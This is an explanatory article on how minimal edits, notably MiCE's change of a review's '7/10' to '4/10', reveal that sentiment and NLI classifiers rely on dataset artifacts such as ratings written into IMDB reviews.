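# How small edits to a text reveal that a classifier relies on dataset artifacts, such as the score written in a film review

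## Background: classifiers, dataset artifacts and small edits

A text classifier is a program that sorts texts into fixed categories, such as spam and not spam, or favourable and unfavourable film reviews. Classifiers sometimes score well on tests because an incidental feature of the texts happens to correlate with the right answer. One way to detect this is to change as little of a text as possible and see whether the classifier's answer changes. In a well-known case, a classifier's label for a film review flipped when "7/10" became "4/10" and every other word stayed the same.

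### Training, testing and shortcuts

Developers train a modern classifier on examples instead of writing its rules by hand. Each example is a text with a gold label, the answer that the dataset counts as correct. A training algorithm runs the classifier on these examples, compares each prediction (the label the classifier gives) with the gold label, and adjusts the classifier's internal numbers so that the two match more often. The developers then run the trained classifier on a test set, which contains examples not used in training. Accuracy is the share of test predictions that match the gold labels.

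Testing a model on held-out examples guards against overfitting, where the model fits quirks of its training examples and does badly on new ones. It doesn't guard against quirks that the new examples share. Researchers usually collect one large pool of examples and split it at random into training and test sets, so the pool's quirks turn up in both. A rule that exploits one of these quirks therefore works on the test set too.

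Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small neural network on a toy problem: telling pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement. When position no longer matched shape, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned only where the objects were. At least three rules fit the training pictures: go by shape, go by position, or count white pixels, since the moons are smaller. Tests on pictures from the same source cannot show which rule a network follows.

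A shortcut, in this sense, is a decision rule that works on the usual test set and fails elsewhere. Geirhos and colleagues also describe a classifier that detected pneumonia on X-ray scans from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify a scan's hospital from signs such as a metal token in the image, and combined this with that hospital's rate of pneumonia.

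A shortcut needs something in the data to exploit. A dataset artifact is a link between a feature and the label that comes from how people collected the data and not from the task itself. It might seem that a bigger dataset would wash such links out. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, worked out why it does not. Suppose that a word such as "amazing" is equally common in positive and negative texts, but that the people building the dataset are biased: when they come across a negative text with the word in it, they throw it back with probability *r* and draw another. Among the texts in the finished dataset that contain the word, the share with a positive label is then

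1 / (2 − *r*).

With no bias, the share is one half. If the collectors discard every second such text, the share is two thirds, and it stays near two thirds whether they gather a thousand texts or a million. More data from the same process only makes the skew easier to detect, and a model that uses the skew will score better on a test set from that process. The discarding is a mathematical convenience, not a theory of how people behave, but the result holds for any collection habit with the same effect.

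Research on small edits often uses two models, BERT and RoBERTa, which are both first trained on unlabelled text. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT to fill in words hidden at random in books and Wikipedia articles. A user then adds one output layer and trains the whole network on labelled examples of a particular task, a step called fine-tuning. For RoBERTa, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) kept most of that recipe but trained for longer, in bigger batches, and on more than 160 GB of text instead of BERT's 16 GB. This pretraining gives a model a good deal of general knowledge about language, but fine-tuning depends on labelled examples, so artifacts in those examples can still shape what the model does.

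### The IMDB film reviews

Much of the work on sentiment (whether a text is favourable or unfavourable) uses one dataset of film reviews. In *Learning Word Vectors for Sentiment Analysis*, Maas, Daly and colleagues (2011) took 50,000 reviews from the Internet Movie Database (IMDB) and split them evenly into training and test sets. Half of the reviews are positive and half are negative, so random guessing gives 50% accuracy.

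IMDB reviewers give each film a score from 1 to 10 stars, and the dataset's labels come from those scores rather than from anyone reading the reviews. A score of 4 or less makes a review negative, and 7 or more makes it positive. Maas and colleagues excluded reviews with a 5 or a 6 from the labelled data because they wanted only clear-cut opinions. Each file's name includes the score, but a classifier normally gets only the text inside the file. According to the dataset's README, *Large Movie Review Dataset v1.0*, the file 200_8.txt in the positive test folder holds review number 200, whose author gave the film 8 out of 10.

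Maas and colleagues guarded against one shortcut. They found that in an older collection of 2,000 reviews, 1,299 were about a film that at least one other review covered. About half of the reviews in each test portion matched a training review in both film and label, so a classifier could do well by associating a character's name with a label. They therefore limited the new dataset to 30 reviews per film and used different films in the training and test halves. The best system in the 2011 paper reached 88.89% accuracy, and a classifier that used only which words occur in each review, not their order, reached 87.80%.

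The precaution about films did not address the scores that some reviewers repeat in their text. *Learning the Difference That Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton, 2019) reproduces an IMDB review that contains the words "3 stars out of 10". In a review like that, the rating in the text is close to being the gold label itself. A rule that looks only for a number out of ten would be right on most such reviews in both the training and test halves, but it would have no basis for classifying a review that leaves the number out.

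Earlier researchers had noticed this problem. Pang, Lee and Vaithyanathan (2002), in *Thumbs up?*, chose film reviews partly because reviewers often sum up their opinion in a rating that a program can extract, which saved labelling by hand. Pang and Lee (2005), in *Seeing stars*, used a program to remove explicit ratings from the text when they assembled a collection for predicting ratings. Maas and colleagues describe no such step for the IMDB data, and the review with three stars out of ten shows that some ratings remained in the text.

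### Hypotheses without premises

The evidence that made artifacts a central worry came from a different task, natural language inference (NLI). An NLI model is given a premise and a hypothesis and has to decide whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or leaves it open ("neutral"). These labels describe how the two sentences are related, so the question makes no sense without the premise.

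In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) removed the premises from SNLI, a widely used NLI dataset, and trained a classifier on the hypotheses alone. They used fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier that uses only words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of the test examples correctly, compared with 34.3% for always choosing the most common label. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with a wider range of texts, the classifier got 53.9% and 52.3% on the two test sets, compared with about 35% for the most common label.

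These artifacts come from how the datasets were made. Crowd workers saw a premise, often the caption of a photograph, and had to write one hypothesis for each label. They worked fast and fell back on habits. To contradict a caption, many added a negation, so "nobody", "no" and "never" became signs of contradiction. To write something that the premise entails, they removed details, replacing a dog with an animal or an exact number with "at least". For the neutral label, they tended to add a reason or a purpose. The instructions may have encouraged some of this, since SNLI's sample answers included "animals outdoors" for entailment and puppies running "to catch a stick" for neutral. Length is also a clue to the label, since half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more words or punctuation marks are neutral. Similar artifacts appear when language models replace the workers. *Hypothesis-only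 Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that classifiers that saw only the hypothesis also did well on NLI data written by language models.

To test whether models that see both sentences use these cues, Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set into examples that the hypothesis-only classifier got right, which they called easy, and the rest, which they called hard. The strongest of three NLI models of the time scored 93.4% on the easy examples and 72.7% on the hard ones. They concluded that such models "rely heavily on annotation artifacts". The gap is consistent with that conclusion but does not prove it, because the hard examples may be hard for other reasons too. A classifier that succeeds on half of the input shows that the data contains a cue, but finding out whether another model uses that cue requires changing it and checking how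 that model's predictions respond.

The same caution applies to the large language models of 2025 and 2026, which often answer without any training on the particular task. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, deleted every noun from new NLI examples that none of the eight models they tested could have seen. The models kept 50–75% of their above-chance accuracy on examples in the style of MultiNLI, but only 37–57% on examples that avoided the best-known cues. All eight did better on the MultiNLI style. So the cues still help when much of the meaning is gone, though they may not explain the whole gap, because the two sets of examples also differ in length. With the nouns back in place, the models were right on 93–98% of the examples that avoided the cues, so they could also draw the inference without them.

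In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave twelve language models the answer options of multiple-choice questions without the questions. All twelve scored well above chance, and GPT-5 got 55.7% on a set of school science questions. The models' written reasoning was sometimes shallow (one chose a number for being the "messiest") but was more often an attempt to infer the missing question, which is not really cheating. In one shallow case, the options were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. The model correctly chose the engine because it was the only option that did not belong in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, which was also a correct answer to the hidden question, the model no longer got it right.

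### Three kinds of edit

Replacing the engine with a stove is a minimal edit: a change to as little of a text as is needed to reach a stated result. Researchers have wanted quite different results from such edits, and the differences matter for what a flip, a change in the model's prediction after an edit, can tell them. Take an invented review:

> My sister chose this romance. The acting is superb.

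Its gold label is positive, and suppose that a classifier predicts positive as well.

To make a contrastive edit, a person or a search program looks for the smallest change that makes the classifier predict a chosen other label, here negative. Replacing "superb" with "wooden" might be enough, and a good classifier should respond to that change. But replacing "romance" with "horror film" might also be enough. Since the opinion of the acting is the same as before, that flip suggests that the classifier treats the genre as a sign of a negative review. This is a realistic worry, because Kaushik and colleagues found that classifiers trained on the original IMDB reviews were sensitive to mentions of genre.

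A label-changing edit is meant to change the gold label, whatever the classifier predicts. If an editor replaces "superb" with "dreadful", any reader would now call the review negative, and a classifier that still predicts positive is wrong. A person judges whether the edit has succeeded, so nobody needs to run a model while making it.

A label-preserving edit should change neither the gold label nor a sound classifier's prediction. For example, "My brother chose this romance" adds no information about the film. To create an adversarial example, an attacker tries edits of this kind, which no reader would care about, until one flips the prediction. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) had experts write label-changing edits as a stricter test. They call adversarial examples "almost the methodological opposite" of their own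 examples.

| Kind of edit | Change to the invented review | Gold label afterwards | Prediction that signals a fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive, as a search might find it | "romance" to "horror film" | positive | negative |
| Label-changing | "superb" to "dreadful" | negative | positive |
| Label-preserving | "sister" to "brother" | positive | negative |

The categories overlap because a contrastive edit is any edit that changes the model's prediction, whether or not it also changes the gold label. Swapping the genre changes the prediction but not the gold label, so it is both a contrastive edit and an adversarial example.

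It is harder to decide whether an edit to a rating changes the correct label. If the invented review ended with "8/10" and an edit changed this to "3/10", the praise for the acting would remain, and a reader might well think the number was a slip. But under the rule that produced the IMDB labels, a review with three stars is negative, whatever else the reviewer wrote.

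## How an automatic edit search found that a classifier reads the score

Someone who suspects that a classifier relies on ratings can test this by changing a rating in a review. Without that suspicion, they have an enormous number of possible edits to choose from in a review of a few hundred words. Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020) automated this search with MiCE, a program they describe in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*. They built it to explain individual predictions, and began to suspect that the classifier relied on ratings only when they read some of the program's edits to film reviews.

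### Why this label and not that one?

A good explanation depends on the alternative that the person asking has in mind. Ross and colleagues take this idea from philosophy and cognitive science, where a long line of work finds that people explain an event by contrasting it with something that did not happen. In one of their examples, the place to find a clean pillow case that is not in use is the drawer. The reason to look there rather than on the bed is that a pillow case on the bed is in use, while the reason to look there rather than in the laundry hamper is that the pillow cases in the hamper are dirty.

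Most explanation methods for text classifiers at the time did not show what the classifier would have predicted if the writer had chosen different words. An attribution method scores the words of an input by their influence on the prediction, so it might highlight "outstanding" and "7/10" in a positive review. It can only highlight words that are already in the text. An edit can add new ones, which is how MiCE exposed a phrase that Ross and colleagues had planted in another model's training data.

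The definition of a contrastive edit is short. Let f be the classifier, which stays fixed throughout, and let x be a text made up of tokens (words or pieces of words). The classifier's prediction for the text is f(x) = y_p. Now choose any other label, y_c. A contrastive edit e turns x into a new text e(x), which may be longer or shorter than the old one, such that

f(e(x)) = y_c.

This equation doesn't include the gold label or the size of the edit, so replacing the whole review with a scathing one would satisfy it. Ross and colleagues therefore also want the edit to be small, because people rarely cite every cause when they explain an event, and to read like natural text for its domain. If the edited text didn't read naturally, a flip might mean only that the classifier behaves oddly on gibberish.

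Film reviews have two labels, so an edit can only aim for the other one. For tasks with more labels, the experiments aim for the label to which the classifier gave the second-highest probability, but a user can choose any label. In one example, a reading-comprehension model is given a letter and asked how Ann and her children will travel to Linda's home. The letter's writer promises to meet them at the train station, and the model answers "by train". To change the answer to "on foot", MiCE changed the meeting place from the station to "your home on foot", and the model's answer changed as intended.

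### Training the editor

MiCE needs a second model, the editor, to propose new wording. Ross and colleagues used T5, a language model pretrained to fill gaps in text. Without further training, T5 fills a gap with whatever fits the surrounding words, so it adds more praise to a glowing review. The first stage of MiCE trains it to use a label as well.

For each training review, the program blanks out some of the words, writes the review's label in front, and trains the editor to restore the missing words. For the invented review from the previous section, the input might be "label: positive", followed by "My sister chose this ___. The acting is ___." The editor has to produce "romance" and "superb". After thousands of these examples, it has learned which words tend to go with which label. Later, the program can put "negative" in front of a positive review and get negative wording back.

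The program does not choose the blanks at random. It looks for the words that matter most to the classifier, using the classifier's gradients. A neural classifier turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and computes a raw score for each label from these vectors. The gradient measures how fast a score would change if one of those numbers changed slightly. If s is the score for the label in question and v_ij is the j-th number in the vector for token i, the importance of that token is

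a_i = Σ_j |∂s / ∂v_ij|,

the sum of the sizes of all its gradients. During training the program blanks out the tokens with the highest values, and the share that it blanks out varies at random between 20% and 55%. Neighbouring blanks merge into one gap, and the editor may fill a gap with any number of words.

Ross and colleagues tried two sources for the labels in front of the training reviews. A developer who has the classifier's training data can use the gold labels, and an outsider without them can run the classifier and use its predictions.

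The editor in these experiments learned from the same reviews as the classifier. If the scores written in those reviews correlate with the labels, the editor can learn that a negative review may end in "4/10". That makes it good at proposing edits that exploit an artifact, but the words it inserts also reflect patterns it learned itself, as well as those the classifier uses.

### Searching for a small edit

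Both models stay fixed in the second stage. The program takes a new review, ranks its tokens by importance, blanks out a fraction of them, and puts the contrast label in front. The editor then writes 15 versions, and the classifier labels each one.

It is difficult to decide how much of the review to blank out. If the share is too small, the editor may be unable to change the prediction, and if it is too large, the edit will rewrite more than necessary. MiCE searches for a good value between 0% and 55% by binary search, which halves the remaining range at each step. It starts in the middle, at 27.5%. If one of the 15 versions flips the prediction, it tries 13.75% next. If no version flips there, it goes up to about 20.6%, and if that works, down to about 17.2%. MiCE makes four such steps, which narrow the range to about 3.4 percentage points.

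The IMDB reviews in these experiments average about 230 tokens, so the smallest share the search can reach in one round, 3.4%, is about eight tokens. The final edit can be even smaller, because the editor can put back some of the original words.

When no version flips the prediction at any level, the program keeps the three versions that brought the classifier closest to the contrast label and starts another round from those. This is a beam search with a beam width of three. MiCE allows at most three rounds.

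After MiCE finds a flip, it probably finishes the current round and does not start another. Ross and colleagues write that the search stops as soon as it finds a flip, but a binary search that has just succeeded still has smaller shares to try, and they also say they report the smallest edit when MiCE finds several.

The cost follows from these settings. From the second round on, the program works with

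3 texts in the beam × 4 search levels × 15 versions = 180 candidates.

The editor has to generate each candidate, and the classifier has to label it. The program also computes gradients once for each of the three texts. The first round starts from a single text and needs only 60 candidates, so the largest search involves 60 + 180 + 180 = 420 candidates per review. An IMDB edit took about 15 seconds on average, so Ross and colleagues ran MiCE on a random 5,000 of the 25,000 test reviews. Even that sample amounts to about 21 hours of searching.

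### Measuring the edits

Ross and colleagues judge the edits by three numbers. One is the flip rate, the share of texts for which MiCE finds an edit that changes the classifier's prediction to the contrast label.

Minimality, despite its name, measures how large an edit is, so lower is better. It is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn the original into the edited text, divided by the number of words in the original. The invented review "My sister chose this romance. The acting is superb" has nine words. Replacing "superb" with "wooden" takes one substitution, so the edit's minimality is 1/9, or about 0.11. Replacing "romance" with "horror film" takes a substitution and an insertion, so its minimality is 2/9, or about 0.22.

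Fluency compares how predictable the two texts are. The program hides each token in turn and measures how badly an ordinary T5 model guesses it. It averages this loss over each text, then divides the edited text's average by the original's. If the average loss falls from 2.00 to 1.96, fluency is 0.98. A value near 1 means that the edited text is about as predictable as the original, but doesn't guarantee that it makes sense as a whole. A review that praises a film throughout and then gives it 4/10 should do quite well on this measure, because almost every word is as easy to guess as before.

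### How small the edits are

The classifier for the film reviews was RoBERTa-large, the bigger version of RoBERTa, fine-tuned on the IMDB training set. It labelled 95.9% of the test reviews correctly. MiCE found a flip for every one of the 5,000 reviews in the sample. To see which parts of the method mattered, Ross and colleagues also ran it with parts missing:

| Version of MiCE | Flip rate | Minimality | Fluency |
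|---|---|---|---|
| Full method, editor trained with predicted labels | 100% | 0.173 | 0.981 |
| Full method, editor trained with gold labels | 100% | 0.185 | 0.979 |
| Random blanks in training, predicted labels | 100% | 0.257 | 0.958 |
| Random blanks in training, gold labels | 100% | 0.302 | 0.952 |
| No training of the editor | 99.5% | 0.360 | 0.960 |
| No labels in training or search | 99.4% | 0.369 | 0.966 |

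The flip rate barely differs between versions of the editor. Even an editor that uses no labels changes the classifier's prediction in 99.4% of cases, if the search can replace enough words. We therefore learn almost nothing about a classifier from the mere existence of a contrastive edit. The versions differ mainly in edit size (minimality), and the labels affect it most. Using a label only in the search gives a minimality of 0.362, and using it only in training gives 0.327. Using it in both makes the edits about half that size.

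Even with the full method, a minimality of 0.173 means about 40 changed words in a 230-word review, which is enough to change the opinion it expresses. In one positive review, MiCE changed "joyous, romantic" scenes to "torturous, incoherent" ones and made the review advise readers to "safely skip this film". Any reader would now call that review negative, so a classifier that labels it negative is correct.

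Other edits are harder to judge. In a positive review of a scary film, MiCE changed the "non-cliche" choices the writer enjoyed to "cliched" ones, among other changes, but left the closing remark that the film is "a great choice". The classifier's prediction switched to negative. Whether it should have is a matter of opinion, and because the edit made several changes at once, it's unclear which of them caused the switch.

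The method did less well on tasks with more labels. On newsgroup posts in six categories, it flipped 99.2% of predictions, with a minimality of 0.261 to 0.271. One edit changed a post's predicted category from recreation to society by replacing the writer's first Cubs game with a first "Christian immersion". On RACE, a set of multiple-choice reading questions, it flipped 91.5% to 94.5% of predictions, and the edits were larger still, with a minimality of about 0.33.

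One edit to a RACE story also helps to diagnose a mistake. In the story, George takes Mark up in a small plane and does tricks. Mark, glad to be down again, thanks George for "those two trips" and explains that they were his first and his last. Asked how often Mark went up, the model wrongly answered "twice". MiCE's edit towards the correct answer, "only once", rewrote the joke. This could suggest to a developer that the model may have trouble with language that isn't meant literally, but one edit isn't enough to confirm it.

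### Comparison with edits by people

Ross and colleagues compared MiCE's edits with those experts had made to some of the same reviews for the IMDB contrast set by Gardner and colleagues. The experts had changed each review so that its gold label changed. The comparison used the 76 cases in which the experts' edit also flipped the RoBERTa classifier's prediction, and MiCE flipped all 76 as well. Measured by mean minimality, MiCE's edits were nearly as small as the experts' (0.179 compared with 0.149), and measured by mean fluency, they were about as natural (0.949 compared with 1.01).

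MiCE and the experts mostly made different edits, however. On average, MiCE changed only 29.8% of the original words that the experts changed. That is slightly better than chance, since changing the same number of words at random would hit about 18% of the experts' words.

Ross and colleagues infer that a single review may have several informative edits, and they point out that the experts were trying to change the gold label, not the prediction. The overlap would be low if the classifier sometimes responds to words that a human reader would not think of changing, but also if there were many good ways to turn a positive review into a negative one. An average over 76 reviews cannot separate these two explanations, so telling them apart requires looking at which words were changed.

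### From 7/10 to 4/10

The edit that made MiCE well known changed a review of a film set in the Second World War. The reviewer finds the pairing of stories interesting, the characters impressively deep, and the acting outstanding, and sums up the film as fun and stylized. The review ends with "7/10". Both the gold label and the classifier's prediction were positive.

MiCE changed only the rating, from "7/10" to "4/10", and left all the praise in place, but the classifier now predicted negative. The review has 105 words if the rating counts as one, so the edit's minimality (the share of words changed) is 1/105, or about 0.01, compared with an average of more than 0.17.

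From this one review, Ross and colleagues hypothesized that the classifier had learned to rely heavily on numerical ratings. If so, ratings should appear in MiCE's edits more often than expected from their frequency in the reviews. To check this, they used the edits from the version trained with gold labels and kept only those with a minimality of at most 0.05, because they were looking for simple artifacts that a few words could trigger. That left 902 of the 5,000 reviews, or 18%.

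For each distinct token t, they computed three shares:

p(t) = occurrences of t / all tokens in the original reviews

p_r(t) = removals of t / all removals

p_i(t) = insertions of t / all insertions

The ratio p_r(t)/p(t) shows how much more often MiCE removed a token than its frequency would predict, and p_i(t)/p(t) does the same for insertions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "7/10" makes up one in 5,000 of all tokens but one in 100 of the removed ones. Its removal ratio is then 50. A common word such as "the" may disappear from many reviews and still have a ratio below 1. Ross and colleagues left out tokens that occurred fewer than ten times, since a handful of edits could give those a huge ratio by accident. These were the top five in each group:

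| | Edits that made the prediction positive | Edits that made the prediction negative |
|---|---|---|
| Removed more often than expected | 4/10, ridiculous, horrible, 4, predictable | 10/10, 8/10, 7/10, 9, enjoyable |
| Inserted more often than expected | excellent, enjoy, amazing, entertaining, 10 | awful, disappointed, 1, 4, annoying |

Nine of the twenty entries are numbers, and all nine fit the hypothesis. MiCE replaced low scores with a 10 to get a positive prediction, and high scores with a 1 or a 4 to get a negative one. The pattern is clearest among the removals in the right-hand column, where four of the five words are scores.

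The remaining eleven entries are ordinary words of praise and blame, which a sound classifier should respond to, so the table suggests that the model uses more than numbers. The table covers only the reviews in which a very small edit was enough, and reviews with a rating are likely to be in that group if the classifier relies on ratings. MiCE changed more of the text in the other 82%, and the ratios for those edits could be quite different. The table also lists only the top words, so it can't be used to work out how many of the 902 edits involved a rating.

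The removals are better evidence than the insertions. MiCE uses the classifier's gradients to select which words to blank out, so if it keeps removing ratings, the classifier is sensitive to them. The editor that fills the gaps was trained on reviews containing the same ratings. It might insert "4" into a negative review because of that training, while another change in the same edit causes the flip. The edit from 7/10 to 4/10 made no other change, so it shows that the rating caused the flip, which the table alone can't show.

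Ross and colleagues write that when a review contains a numerical score, the classifier "may ignore the content of the review" and go by the score alone. They are right to say "may", because the example proves only that the rating outweighed everything else in one review. The classifier could have given some weight to the rest of the text and still followed the rating. Finding out how often a rating determines the prediction requires a more direct test, in which someone changes only the ratings in many reviews.

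### What the search cannot promise

The search takes a lot of computation, which is the first shortcoming that Ross and colleagues discuss. This leads to a second shortcoming: the program can try only a few hundred candidates, so its edits are not strictly minimal. For future work, Ross and colleagues suggest a stricter definition, under which an edit is minimal if no part of it would flip the prediction by itself. Checking this by brute force is impractical for a typical edit. If an edit changes 40 separate words, there are 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion, ways to keep some of the changes and undo the others.

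The average edit may therefore contain changes unrelated to the flip, and a reader who takes every changed word as a clue will be misled by some of them. Swapping one rating for another doesn't have this problem, because the edit has no smaller part to test.

Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, check such programs without knowing the ideal edit, by using the original text as a reference. They give the edited text back to the program and ask for an edit in the other direction. If MiCE has changed 7/10 to 4/10, restoring the 7/10 would make the prediction positive again, so a one-word edit is known to exist. If MiCE returns a much larger edit, it has missed a smaller one.

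MiCE also needs the classifier's gradients, so it works only on neural networks whose internals the user can access. As Ross and colleagues describe it, the method can't be used on a company's model that returns only labels.

They also warn against adding the edits to the training data. A review full of praise that ends in 4/10 and is labeled "negative" would train the next classifier to rely even more on the score. *Parallel Universes, Parallel Languages* (2026), a study of edits in several languages, likewise distinguishes contrastive edits from edits for training data, which have to change the gold label.

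### Repairs and replacements

Later work has mostly tried to reduce the computation the search needs or improve the text. In *CREST* (2023), Treviso, Ross (the first author of MiCE) and colleagues dropped the binary search and trained a separate model to pick out up to a fixed number of words that matter for a label. A T5 editor then fills the gaps in much the same way as before. *Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals* (Betti, Abrate and colleagues, 2023) also blanks out the words that matter most to a prediction and refills them.

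Treviso and colleagues argue that keeping edits small makes them less likely to produce the intended label. They used a RoBERTa classifier that had played no part in the editing to label IMDB reviews edited by several methods. It agreed with the intended label for 93% of the human edits and 72% of MiCE's. When they skipped MiCE's binary search and always blanked out half of the review, agreement rose to 83%, but the edits became more than three times as large. CREST reached 93% with half of the words blanked out, but its edits were also very large. Two people who rated 50 of the film reviews found the human edits the most convincing and CREST's more convincing than MiCE's.

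The 72% needs careful interpretation. Treviso and colleagues had switched off the step in which MiCE checks that its edits work, to make the comparison fair, so some edits may not have flipped even the classifier they were meant for. More importantly, agreement between classifiers is the right test for someone who wants edits that change the meaning of a review, but someone looking for faults in one model may be most interested in an edit that fools only that model.

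Ross, Marasović and Peters published their code and their trained classifiers and editors in the repository *Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, but the code depends on AllenNLP, a software library that its developers no longer maintain. *Counterfactual Explanations for Domain Specific NLP Systems* (Benoit Cea, 2026) rebuilds MiCE on current libraries as MMiCE, where the extra M stands for "multilingual". The new version uses smaller editors and a form of fine-tuning that needs fewer computing resources. It handles Chilean tweets (hate speech or not) and Spanish radiology reports as well as IMDB. On the film reviews it flipped every prediction, with a minimality of 0.146 for an English editor and 0.133 for a multilingual one.

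Benoit Cea sets these figures against 0.173 for the original MiCE and concludes that MMiCE makes smaller edits. But the figures are not directly comparable, because MMiCE edited reviews for a BERT classifier instead of RoBERTa-large and measures distance in characters instead of words. MMiCE also took about 44 seconds per edit, compared with 1,254 seconds for the original code when Benoit Cea ran it. Ross and colleagues reported about 15 seconds in 2020, however, so much of the 28-fold speed-up must come from the conditions under which the old code ran. The thesis does establish that the method still works, and that it works in Spanish.

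The larger change since 2023 is that researchers can ask a large language model for an edit. *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (2024) treats prompting as a separate family from methods like MiCE, which first identify words and then replace them. FIZLE, the method in *Zero-shot LLM-guided Counterfactual Generation* (2024), gives the model no examples to imitate. On IMDB reviews, GPT-4o's edits were about as small as those of human experts, with an edit distance of 0.133 compared with 0.136.

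GPT-4o's edited reviews were much easier to classify, though. A sentiment classifier labelled 95.4% of them correctly, compared with only 84.8% of the experts'. A likely explanation is that a good language model, when asked to make a review negative, changes the reviewer's opinion. It has no information about the classifier, and nothing in the request specifically directs it to change the one number the classifier depends on.

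*CEval* (Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer, 2024) compared the two approaches on 488 IMDB reviews and on NLI examples, and found that no method was best at everything. Programs like MiCE that work with the classifier were better at flipping predictions with small changes, but their text was often worse. LLaMA-2, an open language model given a simple prompt, wrote better text but met the criteria for a contrastive edit less reliably.

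*iFlip* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) combines the two. A language model proposes an edit, the classifier labels it, and if the prediction has not changed, the language model gets feedback and tries again. The feedback can be the classifier's confidence, a list of the words that an attribution method ranks highest, or the language model's own criticism of its last attempt. As in MiCE, the loop ends as soon as the prediction changes. Wang and colleagues found this stopping rule essential, because further rounds sometimes undid an edit that had already worked.

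On IMDB reviews with a BERT classifier, how much iFlip improves on a single prompt depends on the language model. With the small OLMo2-7B, a single FIZLE prompt flipped 58.5% of predictions, and iFlip flipped between 96.4% and 98.5%, depending on the feedback. With the much larger LLaMA 3.3-70B, the single prompt flipped 92.4% and iFlip between 99.2% and 100%. The difference is greater for news articles sorted into four categories, where single prompts flipped 16% to 42% and iFlip 73% to 98%. Wang and colleagues did not compare iFlip with MiCE, which flipped 100% on IMDB in 2020 but with a different classifier, so it remains unclear whether iFlip finds flips more reliably. iFlip needs far fewer attempts per text than MiCE, but each takes a much bigger model.

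For finding artifacts, the kind of feedback may matter more than the flip rate. A list of influential words that includes "7/10" directs the language model to the rating, much as the gradients did in MiCE. The language model's own criticism of its edit contains no such hint and will tend to suggest stronger words of blame. Both kinds of feedback lead to a flip, but only an edit confined to the rating would show that the classifier relies on it.

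Newer methods do not guarantee the smallest possible edit either. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has language models explain their own predictions by writing edited inputs. It measures how much of the original text each edit preserves, but warns that a good score on this measure does not mean the edit is the smallest possible.

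## Two tests of the finding: changed scores and a planted phrase

MiCE's edit from 7/10 to 4/10 did not show how often a rating decides the prediction. Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues (2021) measured this in *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* by changing the ratings in 100 reviews. Ross and colleagues instead planted an artifact in a model's training data and checked whether MiCE's edits exposed it.

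### Changing the rating in 100 reviews

Pezeshkpour and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on 5,000 IMDB reviews and chose 100 test reviews that contained a rating. They made three copies of each test review, changing only the rating. They deleted the rating in one copy and replaced it with ten minus the rating in another, so that a 1 became a 9. In the third, they set it to 1 for positive reviews and 10 for negative ones.

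| Change to the rating | Predictions that flipped | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted | 9% | 5% to 16% |
| Replaced with ten minus the rating | 34% | 25% to 44% |
| Set to the opposite extreme | 38% | 29% to 48% |

The intervals, which the paper does not report, are Wilson intervals, a standard estimate of how far a share measured on 100 cases may be from the true share. They are wide, so the four extra flips in the last row are too few to show that an extreme rating has more effect than an inverted one. But the difference between deleting and inverting a rating is much too large to be due to chance.

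Some flips could come from editing the text at all, whichever word is changed. Pezeshkpour and colleagues report no control for this in the film reviews, such as deleting some other word, but in their similar experiment on tweets, hiding a random word flipped 1.8% of predictions. Film reviews are much longer than tweets, so losing one word should affect them even less, and most of the 9% probably comes from the rating itself.

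BERT didn't go by the score alone in this test, as Ross and colleagues had suggested a classifier may do. When every rating was set to the opposite extreme, 62 of the 100 predictions stayed the same, whereas a classifier that used only the score would have changed almost all of them. Some later accounts of the finding are too strong. For example, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) write in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* that sentiment classifiers trained on IMDB learn to "largely ignore the review text" when it contains a rating.

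These figures don't give the rate for the classifier that MiCE edited, RoBERTa-large, which is a stronger model and learned from 25,000 reviews instead of 5,000. It was right on 95.9% of test reviews, compared with 93.2% for BERT. Training on more reviews exposes a classifier to more ratings, which could strengthen the shortcut, but it also teaches the classifier more about the rest of the text. Ross and colleagues did not change ratings systematically, so we don't know which effect was larger.

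### Why deleting a rating does so little

A simple model explains why inverting a rating flips about four times as many predictions as deleting it. It comes from Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, who worked out how a shortcut combines with the rest of a text. They assume that, among texts with the same label, the shortcut is unrelated to the other content, and that the classifier has learned the probabilities in its training data exactly. If *p* is the predicted probability of a positive label, the classifier's log-odds, log(*p*/(1 − *p*)), are then a sum:

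log-odds = c + λ(s), where λ(s) = log [P(s | positive) / P(s | negative)].

Here c is the contribution of the rest of the text, and λ(s) is the contribution of the shortcut when its value is s, such as a low rating.

λ for the IMDB ratings can be estimated from counts in *Finding Dataset Shortcuts with Grammar Induction*, by Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2022). They found low ratings in 429 training reviews, of which 96.8% were negative. Since the dataset has as many positive as negative reviews, λ for a low rating is about log(0.032/0.968), or −3.4. They found a high rating or a similar phrase, such as "highly recommended", in 486 reviews, of which 98.8% were positive, so λ for this group is about +4.4.

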